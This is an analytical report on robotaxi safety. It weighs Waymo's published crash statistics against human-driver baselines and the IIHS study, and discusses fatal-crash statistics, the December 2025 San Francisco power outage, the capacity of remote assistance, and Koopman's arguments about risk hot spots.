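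The global rules the UN forum adopted in June 2026 cover much more than motorway lane keeping. The draft relied on a safety case, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, physical tests, and monitoring of vehicles after release. A new UN regulation normally takes effect about six months after the UN notifies member countries, so the rules were probably not yet in force in early December 2026. The United States doesn't belong to the agreement under which countries accept each other's UN approvals, and manufacturers there certify their own vehicles.

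A car with a fixed braking rule can pass Regulation 157's collision test without calculating any probabilities, as long as it avoids every crash that the model driver would avoid.

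## Does the road record show that these systems can scale?

Unlike tests before release, a crash record doesn't depend on models of traffic and human drivers. Waymo has by far the largest published record for cars with nobody at the wheel. Its latest comparison covers 271.3 million rider-only miles up to June 2026. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, 82% fewer with any injury, and 82% fewer in which an airbag went off. It had reported reductions of 92%, 82% and 83% for the miles up to December 2025, which totaled just over 170 million.

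### How Waymo makes the comparison

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires. For the human rate, it uses police crash records and mileage estimates from the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. About a third of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate. It also weights the human rate toward the districts where its cars drive most, because dense areas have more crashes per mile. It doesn't adjust for time of day, because the human mileage figures are annual averages.

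The 95% reduction in serious crashes rests on very few events. Waymo reports 55 fewer serious crashes than the human average, which implies about 58 expected crashes and three actual ones. The 95% confidence interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be from 85% to 99%. Waymo also counts a crash as serious only after it has obtained the police report. If two more reports confirmed serious injuries, the reduction would fall to 91%. The exact percentage is uncertain, but the reduction is clearly large. The figure for all injuries is much more certain because it rests on more crashes, about 183 against 1,024 expected.

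Waymo's researchers published the method in a peer-reviewed journal, with results for the first 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles. Anyone can download the current data and repeat the calculation.

### An outside check

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) independently compared the crash rates of automated cars and human drivers for the insurers' institute IIHS. They read the reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars and kept only those they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This removed 78% of the crashes, many of them trivial scrapes. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of the remaining crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% fewer (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

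The two analyses disagree most about San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues found 35% fewer crashes of all severities there and 76% fewer injury crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. Much of the difference comes from the human baseline, which is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's analysis and 1.27 in Teoh's. Teoh and colleagues used police reports from the whole urban area, including Oakland, and did not correct for unreported crashes. Correcting for these, as Waymo did, accounts for a factor of about 1.5, so most of the gap between the baselines must come from other choices, such as the weighting towards dense districts.

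The choice of baseline greatly changes the size of Waymo's advantage but doesn't eliminate it, even in a rough comparison that combines the figures least favourable to Waymo. In San Francisco, Waymo's injury crash rate is 47% lower than Teoh and colleagues' human rate, even though Waymo's rate includes minor injuries that people might never report. In Los Angeles, Phoenix and Austin, it is 50% to 63% lower.

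Newer cars explain little of Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% less frequent than for human drivers overall, and 90% less frequent than for people driving the latest generation of cars.

### Tesla, Zoox, Baidu and driverless trucks

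No comparable figures exist for the other US companies. They have to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Zoox had ten crashes that a person might have reported to the police, including some with a supervising driver. That would match the average human crash rate in the IIHS study if Zoox's cars drove 2.5 million miles, but it would be half the human rate over five million miles and two and a half times the human rate over one million.

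The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that Waymo, Zoox and Tesla all claim to be safer than human drivers, and that NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin. Neither an investigation nor a company's safety claim without mileage data establishes a crash rate. Crash figures for Tesla's driver assistance don't show how safely the software drives alone, because a human is there to correct it.

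Baidu's robotaxis drive mainly in China, outside NHTSA's reporting system. Driverless trucks run mostly on freeways, which both comparisons above exclude, so Waymo's record on city streets is not evidence of how safely a 36-tonne truck drives at 65 mph.

Researchers can still compare the kinds of crash that companies report. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to sort crash reports from all US operators into the categories used for human drivers. Among the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car ran into the other vehicle about once for every eight times it was struck. For human drivers, the ratio is one to one. Without Waymo, the ratio was about one to seven, but this estimate comes from so few crashes, mostly Cruise's, that the ratio could be as high as one to two. These ratios can't show which company crashes less per mile.

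### Good averages without good judgement

A driverless car can have few crashes without being good at assessing risk, because it has no human driver who might be drunk, texting or asleep, and it usually keeps to the speed limit. The types of injury crash that Waymo has avoided are at least partly consistent with this explanation.

| Injury crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
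| Between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 |

Steady attention and moderate speed would prevent most single-vehicle crashes, even with crude risk estimates. The low numbers of pedestrian and junction crashes are better evidence of judgement, because other people create many of those dangers and the car has to respond to them. Front-to-rear crashes have fallen least, probably because the car can do little about a driver who hits it from behind.

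Suppose, with invented figures, that 75 out of 100 human crashes come from drinking, distraction, tiredness or speeding, 20 from ordinary misjudgements, and 5 from unusual situations. A system that eliminates the first group, matches people in the second and crashes three times as often in the third would have 35 crashes. That is 65% fewer than people have, even though the system is much worse than people in unusual situations.

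Road type also affects the comparison. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues kept in their analysis were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Their analysis and Waymo's both exclude freeways from the human figures, but only Waymo's adjusts for which city streets its cars use.

Empty cars also make the injury figures look better, because there are fewer people in the crash to hurt. About half of Waymo's cars in the IIHS sample were empty when they crashed. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the difference in how often driverless and human-driven cars' crashes cause injuries. Empty cars can't explain Waymo's lower crash rate, though, since airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off airbags have fallen by 82% as well.

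A crash rate can also miss harm that the car causes without touching anyone. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. When Waymo's cars contributed to a crash, it was nearly always by driving too cautiously.

In one case, a routing error sent a Waymo car onto US Route 101 before it was qualified for freeways. It stopped in the right-hand lane. About two minutes later, an SUV pulled out to pass it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. There is no indication in the account that anyone hit the Waymo car. To match how police databases count vehicles, Waymo's comparison includes only crashes in which another road user or object touches its car, so it would leave this crash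 out.

### Too few miles for deaths

Fatal crashes are too rare for the road record to show much yet. If a fleet averages r fatal crashes per mile, the chance of none in N miles is e^(−rN). That chance drops to 5% when rN is about 3, so after N miles with no fatal crashes, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/N.

The US death rate has been about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). A fleet would have to drive 214 to 273 million miles without a death to show that its rate was lower. Waymo has now driven about that far, but it doesn't publish fatal crashes as a separate category because it considers the mileage too low for a statistically significant result.

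Teoh and colleagues report that Waymo's driverless cars had no fatal crashes in 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. The upper bound on their fatal crash rate is therefore 6 per 100 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. (This is higher than the national death rate partly because a fatal crash between two cars counts once for each driver.) At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had 1.1 fatal crashes on average, and a one in three chance of having none. Their record for those years is compatible with a rate almost three times the human rate, or with one far below it.

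A fleet that has had fatal crashes needs more miles to show that it is safer than human drivers. If its true fatal crash rate were half the human rate, it would typically need about 550 million miles, with six fatal crashes, to show this with 95% confidence. Waymo's record on serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, since many deaths and serious injuries have the same causes. That record would be a poor guide to deaths only if the cars had some unusual failure that tended to kill rather than injure.

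### A fault met once in ten million miles

Suppose the software has a fault that appears once every 10 million miles on average and kills someone in one of every 100 appearances. Over 200 million miles, the fault would appear about 20 times, and there would be an 82% chance that nobody had died from it. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year. If every car had this fault, it would appear about 320,000 times a year and kill about 3,200 people.

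By comparison, human driving over the same distance kills about 35,000 to 45,000 people at the rates above. The fault adds 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles, less than a tenth of the human rate, whatever the size of the fleet. A larger fleet also prevents more crashes as well as causing more. For example, the Los Angeles Times reports that crashes involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, but the newspaper's analysis of federal data found that the crash rate per mile fell.

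Scale does change how much harm a fault can do before engineers correct it. At four million miles a week, the fault in this example appears about once every two and a half weeks. A fleet ten times larger would encounter it four times a week, so the company would probably notice it sooner. But if the correction took another ten weeks, the fault would appear 40 more times instead of four. Waymo took about a month to correct its error with the towed pickup, but nearly two years to correct its errors with chains and gates (see section 4), and a delay that long would matter far more in a national fleet.

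All of this assumes that the rate stays constant as the fleet grows. There are several reasons why it might not.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but many blocked streets while they waited for remote assistance with confirmation checks (see section 5). Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when it had fewer cars.

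*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the consequences. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. In 96% of these cases, the car eventually moved on by itself. One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and a third delayed a public transport vehicle by 41 minutes. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 pm, but most reports of blocked streets came between 6 and 8 pm, because suspending new rides doesn't move cars that are already stuck.

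With the towed pickup in section 4, two cars made the same mistake minutes apart. In a power cut, hundreds of cars can make the same mistake at once. If 829 human drivers each had an independent 1% chance of freezing at a junction during a power cut, about eight would freeze, and an ambulance could probably get round them. Cars with identical software might all cope in 99 power cuts and all freeze in the hundredth. The average number frozen per power cut is the same, but a whole fleet freezing at once can close a city's streets. Crash statistics wouldn't show the difference, because they don't count cars that block an ambulance without hitting anything.

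Each car's request for help was reasonable on its own. A request normally takes a few seconds and may prevent a collision. But the wait grows when many cars send requests at once, and software built on the usual wait will then underestimate the harm of stopping. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stoppages looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That seems right about the immediate cause, although software that took the backlog into account would have helped. Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, which is hard to resolve if the system treats each car as independent.

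Waymo has since given its cars information about power cuts so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. This should prevent the same failure, but other events can affect many cars at once. On 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks and blocked it for hours, according to KQED.

### Why remote assistance may not keep up

Waymo's roughly 70 assistants for 3,000 cars may be ample on a normal day. If each car sends one request an hour at a random moment, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer, about 25 would be open at any time. The chance of more than 70 being open at once would be less than one in a billion. But if 829 cars send requests at the same time, 70 assistants who do nothing else would need about six minutes to reach the last one.

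A larger fleet makes the wait during a surge longer if the company staffs for ordinary days. Random demand varies proportionally less as it grows, so 350 assistants could comfortably handle requests from 30,000 cars, with half as many assistants per car as in the smaller fleet. If a power cut then left 8,290 cars needing help at once, the last would wait about 12 minutes. The company could avoid the longer wait by keeping the same ratio of assistants to cars, but most of the assistants would have nothing to do on most days.

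Assistants also need a working connection to the cars. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the San Francisco power cut knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights, and warns that hundreds of stopped robotaxis could block rescuers after an earthquake. More staff wouldn't help cars that have lost their connection, so those cars need a safe way to clear the road by themselves.

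The emergency services had trouble reaching Waymo too. SFMTA counted 31 calls from the city's dispatchers to the company's hotline, which totalled over two and a half hours. One call lasted 53 minutes, and the dispatcher was on hold for most of it. From 1 July 2026, a state law required companies to connect such callers to a person within 30 seconds, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). At a hearing in March, Waymo told city officials that it had improved its staffing for major incidents but couldn't say how many staff it had added. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), the researcher Missy Cummings argues that regulators need rules for how companies use remote assistance.

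### New cities, snow and new software

About 89% of the miles in Waymo's comparison come from Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, and the rest from Austin and Atlanta. None of these cities gets much snow, which hides lane markings and lengthens stopping distances. In July 2026, Waymo was preparing to drive without anyone at the wheel in Denver, which gets a lot of snow. It also plans to open in Munich, London and Singapore, and people drive on the left in the last two. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to Waymo's future locations.

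The overall crash rate would change only slowly if a fleet had trouble in a new place. Suppose a fleet has 82% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, then moves 5% of its miles to snowy roads where it crashes ten times as often as before. Its overall reduction would fall only to 74%, even though on the snowy roads it would be crashing 1.8 times as often as the average human driver does on the original roads. People crash more in snow too, so a fair test needs a human rate for snow. Companies should therefore publish results for each new city and season separately, even though collecting enough miles takes longer.

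Software updates raise a similar problem. Waymo's 271 million miles combine many versions, and the current version has driven only a fraction of them. Pooling the versions is reasonable if each is at least as safe as the last, but the August 2025 release made Waymo's cars worse around school buses (see section 5). A release that doubled the rate of serious crashes, from about one in 90 million miles to one in 45 million, would probably cause no serious crashes in its first month.

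### Koopman's objections and the cost of delay

In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman accepts that automated cars should crash no more often than comparable human drivers, but regards this as only the first requirement. He asks readers to imagine that automation cuts US road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. Few people would accept this, even though it would save 30,000 lives a year.

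The example is deliberately extreme, and Koopman doesn't expect it to happen, but it shows that the distribution of harm matters as well as the total. He calls such patterns "risk hot spots", and his examples include school zones, flooded roads, construction sites and blocked fire engines. He would set a separate minimum standard for each major concern, so that a company couldn't offset dangerous driving near schools with fewer crashes elsewhere. He also wants cars to avoid every crash they reasonably can, whoever is to blame.

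Waymo reports 93% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians and 86% fewer with injured cyclists than human drivers, which suggests that its cars are not shifting risk from passengers to people outside. Teoh and colleagues found a cyclist crash rate 1.19 times the human one, but from only three crashes, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.7. Nobody has published a human rate for smaller groups, such as road workers or children getting off buses. Koopman's objection is strongest for these groups, because an average over all pedestrians could hide a problem that affects only a few of them.

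Opponents of delaying deployment point to the harm that human drivers do every day. Waymo estimates that its cars, which drive four million miles a week, prevent one serious-injury crash every eight days. It also cites a modelling study by the research institute RAND, which found that deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. In *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the head of GHSA, the association of state road safety offices, complains that people expect automated cars to be flawless but quietly accept the deaths that human drivers cause.

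This argument depends on which trips the robotaxis replace. If a robotaxi has 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, it could drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile it replaced and still reduce the total number of injury crashes. Empty trips between passengers are therefore unlikely to cancel the reduction. But a ride that replaces a bus journey adds risk, because public transport is safer per passenger mile than cars are, as Koopman points out. Cheap robotaxis could also encourage people to travel more.

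Koopman's standards and the case against delay conflict less when expansion is gradual than when the only choice is between stopping and launching everywhere at once. Suppose Waymo delayed a 200-car launch in a snowy city by a year to test the cars there. Without the delay, those cars would have driven about 14 million miles that year at the fleet's usual mileage, and they would have prevented about three serious-injury crashes if they were as safe in snow as they are in Phoenix.
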